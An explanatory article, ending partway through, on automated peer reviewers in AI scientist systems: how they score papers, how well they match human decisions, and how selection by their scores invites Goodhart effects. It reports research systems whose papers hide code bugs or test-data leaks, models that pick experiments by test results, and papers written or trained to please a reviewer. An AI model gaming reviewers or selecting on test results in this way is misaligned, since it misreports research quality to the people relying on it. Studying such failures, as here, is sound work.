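# Automated paper reviewers as selection signals in AI scientist systems

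## Research systems that review their own papers

An AI scientist system is software built on language models that takes research from idea to finished paper with little or no human work. Most such systems work in machine learning, where experiments are programs and need no laboratory. Many also contain an automated reviewer, a language model prompted or trained to write peer reviews of papers and score them. Developers first used these scores to evaluate the systems' output. Systems now also use them to help decide which papers to keep and what to rewrite, and the scores can serve as the reward for training models to write papers, though a score that works well for one of these purposes may work badly for another.

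### From idea to finished paper

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released with academic partners in August 2024, set the pattern. As Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe it, a run starts from a template, a small working program that the developers supply. One template trains a tiny language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system then goes through five stages:

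- **Idea.** A language model proposes research directions that start from the template and adds them to a growing archive. Each idea comes with a plan of experiments and with the model's own scores for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.
- **Literature check.** The system queries Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and discards ideas too close to published work.
- **Experiments.** A coding assistant edits the template and runs up to five rounds of experiments, keeping notes and replanning after each. If the code crashes or runs too long, it gets up to four more attempts.
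- **Write-up.** The system fills in a blank conference paper section by section from its notes and plots, then searches the literature again for references.
- **Review.** An automated reviewer reads the text of the finished PDF and returns scores, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and a verdict of accept or reject.

In 2024, the system produced an 11-page paper on diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data. The system proposed splitting the network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for local detail, and rated its own idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for novelty. It then rewrote the code and tested it on four toy datasets of points in a plane. The automated reviewer gave the paper 5 out of 10 and rejected it. Papers in these runs cost roughly $10 to $15 each.

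Lu and colleagues' system, the first well-known one of this kind, puts finished ideas and their reviews into an archive, where the scores can guide the next round of ideas. They made little use of the scores for this purpose, though. They generated all the ideas without waiting for reviews so that they could run the work in parallel, and they saw no drop in the average review score.

The successor, *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), relies more on models' judgements during the research. It no longer uses templates and instead writes its own starting code from a broad topic. It also replaces the fixed sequence of experiments with a tree search, in which it runs several versions of an experiment in parallel, a language model picks the most promising one, and new versions branch off from that one. A second model, which can process images, criticizes the figures. One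 paper from this version scored above the acceptance bar at a conference workshop in 2025. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues), published in *Nature* in March 2026, covers both versions.

Newer systems make review part of the research process. ScientistTwo, which a Google Cloud team presented in September 2026, puts its findings through a simulated peer review with rebuttals before it finishes a paper. Part of the evidence that the system works also comes from AI reviewers. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *ScientistTwo* that two AI reviewers gave its papers average ratings of 7.5 and 5.7 out of 10, both above the averages for human papers accepted at leading conferences.

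### How machine learning conferences judge papers

Automated reviewers copy the procedure of human peer review, which in machine learning happens mostly at conferences. Two of the largest are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). ICLR is especially useful for studying peer review because it publishes its decisions on rejected papers as well as accepted ones.

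ICLR's *Area Chair Guidelines* (2024) call for three reviews of each paper. The authors respond in a rebuttal and may revise the paper, and the reviewers can then change their scores. An area chair, an experienced researcher in charge of a batch of submissions, moderates the discussion, writes a meta-review that summarizes the reviews and arguments, and recommends acceptance or rejection. More senior chairs take part in the final decision. The automated reviewer of The AI Scientist also imitates this structure, with five separate machine reviews and a language model as area chair.

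The automated reviewer fills in the review form from NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2022). The form rates three aspects from 1 to 4: soundness (whether the methods hold up and the evidence supports the claims), presentation, and contribution to the field. It also includes an overall score from 1 to 10. A 3 means rejection, for instance because of technical flaws or weak evaluation. Scores of 4 and 5 are borderline, 6 is a weak accept for solid work with no major concerns, and 10 is for papers of award quality. Accepted NeurIPS papers average around 6, according to Lu and colleagues.

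The same score can mean different things at different conferences. A 5 is a borderline accept on the NeurIPS form but falls just short at ICLR. The ICLR scale, as *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reproduces it, has only the values 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and its acceptance threshold is between 5 and 6.

The overall score also does not estimate whether a paper is correct. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied how ICLR 2026 reviewers combined their ratings of separate aspects into an overall score. Contribution predicted the overall score far better than soundness or presentation did, though all three mattered. An earlier analysis, *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), also found that the score correlated most strongly with contribution, followed by soundness. Using a simplified model of the process, Kitch and Shah estimated that nearly 16%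 of decisions would change if all reviewers weighed the aspects in the same way.

The review procedure also does not require anyone to check everything. NeurIPS reviewers rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and those who choose 3, "fairly confident", also state that they did not carefully check the mathematics and other details. In its reviewer guide, ICLR (2024) asks reviewers to judge whether results are correct and rigorous, but does not require them to read the supplementary material, which often contains the code.

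A paper that "passed peer review" at a conference can have been accepted to the main track, which is the central programme, or to a workshop, a smaller side meeting that often welcomes preliminary work. Acceptance standards differ greatly between the two. Lu and colleagues note in *Nature* that the ICLR 2025 workshop that received papers from The AI Scientist accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%.

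### Why developers turn to reviewers

Test suites can check machine-written programs, and proof-checking software can verify formal proofs line by line, but no test for research papers is as easy to run. A computer can rerun the code that produced the numbers in a machine learning paper, but a faulty experiment will often give the same wrong number twice.

In The AI Scientist's language-modelling runs, a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower error is better. Lu and colleagues found that a few of the system's ideas leaked information from later text, so the model could in effect see part of the answer. This lowered the error and made the results look impressive. To find the leak, someone has to read the code and understand what it should have done.

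The diffusion paper had a less obvious fault. Its "local" branch was supposed to work on an enlarged version of the input, but the code used only the first two dimensions of the enlarged version, so the branch received an input of the original size. The automated reviewer asked for more detail about the enlarging step but did not identify the problem. The developers, who had published in that area, said that spotting such shortcomings took some knowledge of the field, and they advised checking the code by hand before trusting any reported result.

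That advice is hard to follow at scale, because the 2024 system could write hundreds of papers in a week, while an expert may need hours to review one. Lu and colleagues call evaluating output automatically at scale "a central challenge" in building such a system, and Sakana AI (2026) says it built the reviewer to judge papers "without exhausting human reviewers". A machine review in 2024 cost between 25 and 50 cents. Lu and colleagues also say they had the system write papers partly because conference reviewing offers a ready-made way to evaluate them.

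Automated reviewers may not be worse than the human reviewers they replace. Human peer review misses major errors, and reviewers often disagree. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews scored higher on every measure they could construct. This is strong evidence that AI can critique papers well, but it doesn't establish how reliable review scores remain once a system selects papers by those scores or writes papers to raise them.

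Nam and colleagues describe a closer check, an audit of ScientistTwo's papers that reruns the released code, compares the written method with the program line by line and verifies that every citation exists. Such an audit can catch faults that no one would see from the text alone. However, it requires the code and the computing time to run it, and it cannot determine whether the question was worth asking or whether the experiment tested it fairly, so a reviewer's judgement is still needed even where audits are available.

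### Four uses of one score

Once a system has a reviewer, its developers can use the score in at least four ways.

Automated reviewers can score finished papers. Lu and colleagues used average scores to compare versions of The AI Scientist that ran on different language models or had different amounts of computing power. These scores don't decide what happens to any single paper, and random errors largely cancel across many papers.

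A system can use reviews to filter its papers, keeping only those that score well. The 2024 design included a proposal to let reviews select the best ideas for "publication" to the system's archive.

Research systems can use automated reviews to **guide revision**, rewriting the paper or running further experiments in response. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that takes a paper through five rounds of reviewer feedback, at about nine hours and $65 per paper.

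They can also **reward a model in training**. The model writes many texts, the reviewer scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely.

In the last three uses, the score is a selection signal, meaning it determines what goes forward. An in-loop reviewer is one whose scores or comments the system uses while producing the paper. A held-out reviewer, human or machine, is one whose judgement the system never sees or optimizes for. *AppliedScientist* has both. Its own reviewer guides the revisions, and a separate one from Stanford scores the resulting drafts.

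A reviewer can judge most papers correctly and still be a poor way to select them. Suppose a system writes 100 papers, of which 10 are correct and 90 have a bug in the code that inflates the result. The reviewer, which sees only the text, accepts 8 of the correct papers and 18 of the wrong ones. It judges 80% of each group correctly, but 18 of the 26 papers it accepts are wrong.

The reviewer's acceptance counts are useful for comparing systems. A better system that writes 30 correct papers in 100 would get 38 of the 100 accepted (24 correct and 14 wrong), against 26 for the weaker one, so the counts rank the two correctly. The reviewer is less reliable as a filter. The weaker system's 26 accepted papers include a higher share of correct ones than its original 100, but 18 of the 26 are wrong.

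Suppose the weaker system revises its rejected papers, fixing the unclear writing and missing comparisons that the reviewer flagged but not the bug. If the 2 rejected correct papers now pass, along with half of the 72 rejected wrong ones, acceptances rise from 26 to 64, of which 54 are wrong. If the developers also train the model on the reviewer's verdicts, it may learn the style that gets papers accepted, until nearly all 100 pass even though only 10 are correct. The score would then fail as a measure too, because this system would score far above the one that writes three times as many correct papers.

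The example makes one deliberately pessimistic assumption, that feedback never leads the system to the bug. When a reviewer notices real faults, revision and training can remove them. How often that happens is an empirical question, and probably depends on what the reviewer is shown.

This general pattern is called Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks quality tends to track it less well once people choose or shape things to score high on it. According to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), the economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975, after monetary statistics broke down when central banks made them targets. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," dates from 1997.

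*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, two of which fit automated reviewers closely. In regressional Goodhart, the score is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so the highest-scoring papers will on average be worse than their scores suggest. This happens when a reviewer is used as a filter, even if no one tries to please it. In extremal Goodhart, hard optimization leads to cases unlike any on which the measure was shown to work. Developers usually validate a reviewer on human-written papers, and a model that trains against it for long enough may write papers unlike any of those.

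In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, particularly on how likely very large gaps are. For an automated reviewer, the rare bad paper that gets a very high score may therefore matter more than the many small misjudgements that make up its average error.

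## How an automated reviewer scores a paper and how well it predicts human decisions

Whether it is safe to select papers by an automated reviewer's score depends partly on how the reviewer produces that score and how well it matches human judgement on papers that no system has optimized for it. The best-documented example is the Automated Reviewer of The AI Scientist. Lu and colleagues describe its latest version in their *Nature* paper and conclude that it predicts conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do. Their results support that conclusion on one average, but the automated and human reviewers make very different errors.

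### From PDF to verdict

The reviewer runs on o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. A review goes through four steps:

1. The system gives o4-mini the content of the paper's PDF and the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines, and tells it to act as an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious machine learning venue.
2. The model fills in the NeurIPS form, with its scores and written comments, and gives a preliminary verdict of accept or reject.
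3. The system repeats this until it has five independent reviews.
4. The model takes the role of area chair, looks for a consensus among the five reviews and writes a meta-review with the final decision.

Unlike conference review, this process has no rebuttal stage, and none of its steps involves opening the code or rerunning an experiment.

The 2024 version used the same form and the same arrangement of five reviews and an area chair, but ran on an earlier model. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also used self-reflection, in which the model criticizes and revises its own draft, and included example reviews in the prompt. The *Nature* paper mentions neither when describing the newer reviewer's steps. Because the model and the prompt both changed, validation results for one version don't carry over to the other.

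### The validation test

Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, counting a verdict as correct if it matched the conference's decision. The first set contained 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024. Because o4-mini's training data might have included these papers and their decisions, Lu and colleagues also used a second set containing only papers from 2025, after the model's training cutoff.

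The human benchmark comes from an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, whose organizers sent about 10% of submissions, chosen at random, to two independent committees. One committee's decision serves as the correct answer, and the other committee's decision is scored against it in place of the automated reviewer's.

The validation uses six measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all papers on which the verdict matches the decision.
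- **False positive rate** is the share of papers humans rejected that the reviewer would accept.
- **False negative rate** is the share of papers humans accepted that the reviewer would reject.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the accuracy on accepted papers and the accuracy on rejected papers, or 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate)/2. Guessing gives 0.5.
- **F1** combines precision *P*, the share of the reviewer's acceptances that humans also accepted, with recall *R*, the share of human acceptances that the reviewer also accepted. The formula is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).
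- **AUC**, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing again gives 0.5.

| Measure | Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
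| AUC | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| False negative rate | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The fall in balanced accuracy from 0.69 to 0.66 may mean that the model had memorized some of the older decisions, but it could also be chance, given the margins of error of 0.04 and 0.03. Lu and colleagues conclude that contamination had a minimal effect at most, which seems fair for o4-mini. Memorization may be a bigger problem with newer models. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that recent models can identify who wrote papers already accepted or rejected from the titles alone.

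### Equal averages from opposite errors

Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, so it can't show whether a reviewer accepts too many papers or too few. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of those that ICLR had rejected and rejected 17% of those that ICLR had accepted. For the human committees, the corresponding rates were 17% and 52%. Both pairs give a balanced accuracy of about 0.66.

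The human error rates imply that the committees accepted fewer than a third of the papers. Of every 100 papers, there were then about 15 that only the first committee accepted and about 12 that only the second accepted. These disagreements nearly cancel out, so the figures don't show that human committees are as strict as the automated reviewer is lenient. The two error rates differ so much because the accepted group is much smaller than the rejected one, so a similar number of disagreements makes up a larger fraction of it.

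The Automated Reviewer, by contrast, errs mostly by accepting papers that ICLR rejected. ICLR accepted about 44 of every 100 papers in the 2025 set. The reviewer accepted about 37 of those 44 and about 29 of the 56 rejected papers, or about 66 in total, 50% more than ICLR. Filtering papers by its verdict would therefore keep about half of those that a conference had rejected.

The reviewer's plain accuracy is 0.63 to 0.65, lower than the human committees' 0.73. Rejecting every paper would also have scored 0.65 on the older set. Lu and colleagues tested subsamples of the data and found no significant difference in accuracy between the reviewer and the humans. However, the reviewer's accuracy has a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points in each direction, so the test could miss a real gap of several points.

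The reviewer's clearest advantage over humans is in F1, where it scored 0.62 and 0.67 against their 0.49, a difference that Lu and colleagues found highly significant. But F1 does not count correct rejections, and it rises when accepted papers make up a larger share of the test set. A program that accepted every paper would have a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 1 on the 2025 set, for an F1 of 0.61, and it would score 0.52 on the older set. Both scores are higher than the human committees' 0.49, so the reviewer's higher F1 is not evidence that it judges papers better than people do.

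A reviewer's leniency would matter less if its scores ranked papers well, because developers could raise the score required for acceptance. AUC can measure how well scores rank papers, but it equals balanced accuracy when computed from accept-or-reject verdicts. The reported AUCs for the reviewer and the humans are almost identical to their balanced accuracies, which suggests that they were calculated from verdicts instead of the 1-to-10 scores. If so, the validation doesn't establish how well the scores rank papers, which matters when a system uses the scores to pick the best of several papers.

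### What human parity means here

The two halves of the comparison use papers from different conferences with different acceptance rates. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison inexact. They say they had no better option because no other main machine learning conference releases all its decisions as ICLR does, and the NeurIPS experiment is the only modern one in which two committees judged the same papers.

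The human benchmark is also lower than it may sound. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) reports that in the NeurIPS result, one committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted, and a paper rejected by one committee still had roughly a 15% chance of acceptance by the other. An automated reviewer that matches this benchmark agrees with a committee about as well as a second, equally noisy committee would.

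A good judge could do better than this, because it needn't add noise of its own. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) measures the noise in reviews of 8,655 ICLR 2025 submissions. Differences between papers accounted for 33% of the variation in individual reviewers' scores, and the rest came from the reviewers. When each paper's roughly four scores were averaged, the share rose to 66%. A second panel of the same size would therefore produce averages that correlate with the first panel's at about 0.66. A perfect judge, which always gave the average score of an unlimited number of reviewers, would reach a correlation of about 0.81, the square root of 0.66.

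The reviewer reached its balanced accuracy with a small model and without access to a rebuttal or discussion, which counts in its favour. But people wrote all the papers in the comparison, so its accuracy could be different on machine-written papers, which it is meant to judge.

### Agreement in newer tests

*Review Arcade* reports less favourable results, on different papers and with simpler reviewers. Hatzel and colleagues used 984 submissions from 2024 and 2025 to ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main computational linguistics conferences. About a third were rejected papers, while most earlier studies of this venue included few or none. Six language models reviewed each paper with five prompts, ranging from a one-line request to detailed instructions that set out the venue's guidelines and told the model to act as a senior expert. Each model wrote single reviews,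 without an ensemble or an area chair.

The venue's overall score runs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. When Hatzel and colleagues averaged over the five prompts, each model's score differed from the average human score by 0.74 to 1.10 points. A program that gave every paper 2.5 would have been off by 0.68. The best combination of model and prompt did only slightly better, at 0.65. The corresponding figure for human reviewers was 0.25.

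The models appear to do better on correlation, which measures whether scores rise and fall together and isn't affected by overall leniency. The strongest model's correlation with human reviewers averaged 0.28 across prompts, compared with 0.26 between human reviewers of the same paper. However, this comparison favors the models because each model's score is matched with the closest human review. On a paper with two reviews, a model's score is matched with the closer one, while a human reviewer's score can only be matched with the other reviewer's.

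Most of the rejected papers had only one review, so this choice helped the models little on them. The models' average correlations on those papers ranged from 0.04 to 0.19. The human figure was 0.41, but it is based on only 26 papers.

The prompt made a large difference, and no prompt was best for every model. GPT-5.4-mini's average error on accepted papers was 0.58 points with its best prompt and 0.88 across all five. A developer who tries several prompts on papers with known decisions and reports the best result will therefore tend to overstate how well the reviewer works on new papers.

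The choice of model can matter even more. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six models reviewed the same 150 papers. When the papers carried a statement that no AI had been used, three of the models rated 96% to 99% of them weak accept or higher. Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet did so for only 7% and 17%. For comparison, ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of valid submissions.

The Automated Reviewer's false positive rate of 0.52 therefore applies only to one combination of model, prompt and threshold, and a developer who switches models has to measure it again. If a model scores papers too leniently on average, a higher cut-off easily corrects this, provided the scores still vary enough between papers. When a model gives nearly every paper about 8 out of 10, its scores do little to separate good papers from bad ones.

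### Repeating and pooling reviews

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give the same paper different scores. Hatzel and colleagues ran their four open-weight models three times on each paper. The three scores were not all the same for 40.5% of papers, and for 22.1% they differed by more than half a point on the five-point scale. The overall statistics varied little between runs, with standard deviations of around 0.02, because random errors largely cancel across many papers.

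Newer models may score papers more consistently. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes an October 2026 study in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland collected nearly 14,000 machine reviews of 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026. The models reviewed every paper ten times under identical conditions. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, did so for just over 30%.

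Voss's description of these figures as a failure of basic reliability seems too harsh. Ten identical scores is a demanding standard, and depending on the model, the scores of 91.5% to 100% of papers stayed within one point across all ten runs. A one-point change doesn't affect the decision on a paper far from the acceptance threshold, but it matters when a paper is close to the threshold or when a system is choosing between candidates with similar scores.

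Random variation of this kind also affects experiments that use automated reviewers. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested whether rewording a paper changes its score. It first had each model review 10 papers ten times, to compare the effect of rewording with the ordinary variation between runs. A system that revises a paper and gets a score half a point higher needs to make the same comparison before treating the rise as an improvement.

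Model updates can also change scores, and repeating a review with the same model won't reveal this. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* warns against treating model scores as stable measures of quality, and recommends that deployers control the reviewer's version and validate its threshold.

Repeating a review is cheap, since those in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cost an average of 5.8 cents each at October 2026 prices. But pooling several reviews removes only part of their error. If each review's error has a shared part with variance *s*², such as a general leniency or a blind spot, and a random part with variance *r*² that is independent across reviews, the average of *n* reviews has an error variance of *s*² + *r*²/*n*. Averaging five reviews by the same model therefore cuts the random variance to a fifth but leaves the shared variance unchanged. Repeatability alone doesn't make a reviewer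 useful, because one that gave every paper a 6 would be perfectly repeatable but couldn't distinguish good papers from bad ones.

Using different models should help because they share fewer mistakes, but they still seem to share many. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. That is respectable for a panel that costs little to run, but well short of eight independent opinions.

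The study also bears on the area-chair step. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer to each other but not to human ratings. Wei and colleagues then had nine AI systems decide on each paper from its reviews. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they used AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they used human reviews.

Part of that gap exists because the conferences based their decisions on those same human reviews. Even so, nine adjudicators can reach a unanimous verdict that differs from the human decision, so agreement among machine reviews is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

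### Good reviews and accurate scores

All the results so far concern scores and verdicts. Studies of the content of reviews are more favourable to AI, and the two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse.

The largest deployment of automated reviewing to date was at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the conference received nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the previous year's number, and that the committee overseeing review tripled to 28,000 members. According to King and Worthington, the organizers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review.

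Authors and other reviewers rated the AI reviews favourably. But as Hatzel and colleagues point out, these ratings don't show whether the AI reached the same judgements as human reviewers, and they may partly reflect how uneven human reviews are.

King and Worthington, whose comparison favoured AI on every measure, used a higher standard of human review. Their 134 human reviews came from RapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on papers before journal submission. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same 124 papers, in one condition with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and in the other with a purpose-built prompt and web search.

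GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged which review in each pair was better, and former journal editors judged a sample of the pairs. To test whether GPT-5.5 simply preferred AI prose, King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. They then checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no fabricated sources.

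This is good evidence that a strong model can write more useful criticism than a well-paid expert, but not about scores, because RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal or meets a specific standard. The reviews are meant to help authors revise, so the study has no acceptance decisions for an AI to predict. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether the papers improved after revision.

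Other comparisons of review text have more mixed results. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In another, two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were written by AI, rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

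The Carnegie Mellon University team that built the CMU Paper Reviewer had expert scientists judge each point in a set of reviews, reasoning that matching scores reveals little about whether the criticisms are useful. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. On the team's own benchmark of 78 papers, 95.5% of the CMU tool's points met the standard for a good point, compared with 59.8% for an automated reviewer from Stanford. However, the CMU tool made only 4.7 points per paper, compared with 11.1 for the Stanford tool.

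Good AI reviews can still miss much of what human reviewers notice. In *Review Arcade*, the best model's reviews contained about half of the weaknesses human reviewers listed, according to an AI judge. Wei and colleagues' panel did only somewhat better, with its eight reviews combined missing 33% to 47% of the human-identified weaknesses, Newsroom America reports. This count excludes concerns that only the models raised, so it measures overlap with human reviewers rather than the quality of the criticism.

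An automated reviewer can describe a paper's faults well and still misjudge whether a conference would accept it. Most papers have real weaknesses, and how much each one matters depends on the venue's standards and on how many other papers are competing for a place. An automated reviewer's score can also match the human score even when its review misses the reason for that score.

An AI scientist system that revises its papers in response to comments depends mainly on the quality of the review's text, while one that filters papers or trains a model on ratings depends on the score. The case that automated reviewers perform at human level is weaker for scores than for text.

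Teo and colleagues want AI to assist human reviewers, not replace them. They argue that tests of AI reviews have focused too much on similarity to human reviews and should put more weight on finding errors. To build a test with known answers, they had a language model insert contradictions into 257 published conference papers, one at a time, which produced 1,164 flawed versions. They also mapped how each paper's claims and evidence depend on one another, to distinguish contradictions in main claims from those in minor details. Review systems were more likely to catch contradictions close to the main claims.

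Such a test avoids the noise in human decisions, but some of its contradictions may be easier to spot than real errors. Human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 didn't fit smoothly with the sentences around them. The test also covers only errors that a close reader could find in the paper. The leak in The AI Scientist's language-modelling experiments was in the code, and a paper can report such results without contradicting itself.

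## Choosing among ideas and experiments during a run

A reviewer of a finished paper evaluates only the work that the system wrote up. By then, language models inside The AI Scientist have discarded ideas, abandoned experiments and picked the results to report. Lu and colleagues checked their paper reviewer against conference decisions but describe no similar check of the models that make these earlier choices. An outside audit in 2025 found that the model choosing between experiments relied heavily on test results, which researchers are supposed to leave out of such decisions.

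### Rating and filtering ideas

In the template-based version of The AI Scientist, the model rates its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The prompt tells it to be "cautious and realistic" and allows up to three rounds of improvement. Nothing outside the model tests these ratings, and the rejected diffusion paper began as an idea the model had rated highly.

The literature check is somewhat more independent, because it brings in published work. Lu and colleagues tell the model to be a harsh critic and let it search up to ten times, with each search returning the abstracts of the ten best matches. The model then decides whether the idea is novel. An idea fails only if the model finds a paper that overlaps with it significantly, so an old idea can pass if the model searches for the wrong words.

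The template-free version drops the three ratings. Its model writes a short research proposal, must search the literature at least once, and then reconsiders the proposal's quality, novelty and feasibility in further rounds. The model still judges its own ideas, but it no longer produces a score to compare with the paper's eventual outcome.

### Searching a tree of experiments

The template-free version makes most of its choices during the experiments. Its tree search has four stages. It first gets a simple program working, then tunes settings such as the learning rate, then carries out the main research plan, and finally runs ablations, which remove or change one component at a time to see how much it matters. Each node in the tree is one version of the experiment, with its code, results and plots, and may run for up to an hour. For the papers that Lu and colleagues sent to a workshop, the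 stages were allowed up to 21, 12, 12 and 12 nodes.

Each node passes through several checks:

1. A language model writes a plan and the code, and the system runs the code. If it crashes, the system marks the node as buggy.
2. If the code runs, the system plots the results, and a model that can read images criticizes the plots. Unclear labels, a missing legend or a misleading graph also make the node buggy.
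3. The system picks several nodes to develop further. It sends some buggy ones back for repair. Among the rest, GPT-4o picks the most promising by their performance, their training dynamics (how the error changes as training goes on) and the quality of their plots.
4. At the end of the stage, a language model picks one node as the starting point for the next stage, and the other branches end there.

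In the second check, a missing legend counts as a failure, just as a crash does, so an experiment can be sent back for repair even when its results are sound. An experiment that leaks test data into training can still pass if its graph is clear. The third check considers performance, so a leak that inflates the results may even help the experiment there.

A language model also defines the performance measures, right after the idea stage. According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper, the system moves from tuning to the main research once its code beats the baseline on those measures. The prompt that asks a model to find an experiment's biggest problem includes the instruction "Never criticize the lack of statistical rigor because we'll take care of that later."

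The system described by Yamada and colleagues reruns the best experiments at the end of each stage with different random seeds, which vary chance elements such as a network's starting values, and reports the mean and standard deviation. This helps reveal when a good result came from a lucky seed. But the reruns happen after the system has chosen them and normally use the same data, so they can't correct for choosing an experiment that happened to suit that test set.

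Lu and colleagues compared budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 nodes for the last two stages of the search and found that the Automated Reviewer's average scores rose with the budget. Each budget had only six papers, from three ideas, with five reviews of each paper. They take the rise in scores as a sign that more computing power improves the research. This is plausible, since a longer search leaves more time to fix bugs and try better methods. But it also produces more results to choose from, and a reviewer that reads only the paper can't tell whether a good result came from a better method or from selecting a lucky one.

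### Why test results should stay out of the choice

Machine learning researchers usually split their data into three parts. They fit a model on the training set, choose between versions on the validation set, and run the chosen version once on the test set to estimate how it will do on new data. Post-hoc selection violates this procedure because the researcher tries many variants, looks at their test results and reports only the best.

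Suppose a researcher tests five models on 1,000 examples, and each has a true accuracy of 80%. Chance gives each test result a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the five errors are independent, the best result will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the true accuracy, so the researcher reports about 81.5% for a model no better than the others. This inflation grows as more models are tested, but it is smaller when the models have correlated errors, as they tend to when tested on the same examples.

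*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that, across 2,047 datasets, using held-out results to choose models, settings or random seeds raised the reported AUC by 0.013 to 0.045. That may be enough to make a method that adds nothing look like an improvement. The part of the gain that comes from exploiting noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it is largest on small test sets.

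### An audit with an invented task

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two open-source research systems, The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, make this mistake. Both systems can take a project from plan to paper with or without human feedback. The researchers looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, reporting only flattering metrics, and post-hoc selection.

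Luo and colleagues invented a task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, that to their knowledge appears nowhere on the internet, because results on familiar datasets would have been hard to interpret. A language model may have seen a public dataset and its best solutions during training, so a high score could come from memory. It may also prefer one dataset over another just because it is popular.

Each example in the task is a sequence of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule determines whether the sequence is labelled "accept" or "reject". The rule requires several conditions to hold at once, for instance that the sequence contains exactly three triangles and that its fourth symbol is red. Other conditions concern whether a count is even or odd, or which shape comes first. The research system has to design a program that learns to classify sequences from labelled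 examples.

Luo and colleagues wrote the rules, so they could set the difficulty, add a known amount of label noise and design equally reasonable metrics. They ran both systems with their default language models, except that they used OpenAI's o3-mini to write code in The AI Scientist-v2 because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been retired.

### The swap experiment

To test for post-hoc selection, Luo and colleagues had the systems carry out 20 research projects and took five candidate experiments from each. They chose candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They gave each set of five to the part of the system that picks the best experiment.

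In a second condition, Luo and colleagues swapped the test results so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and vice versa. They kept everything else the same. A judge that ignored test results would choose as before, apart from random variation. They ran each project ten times per condition, for a total of 200 trials per system in each condition.

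| Rank on training and validation | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, swapped | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

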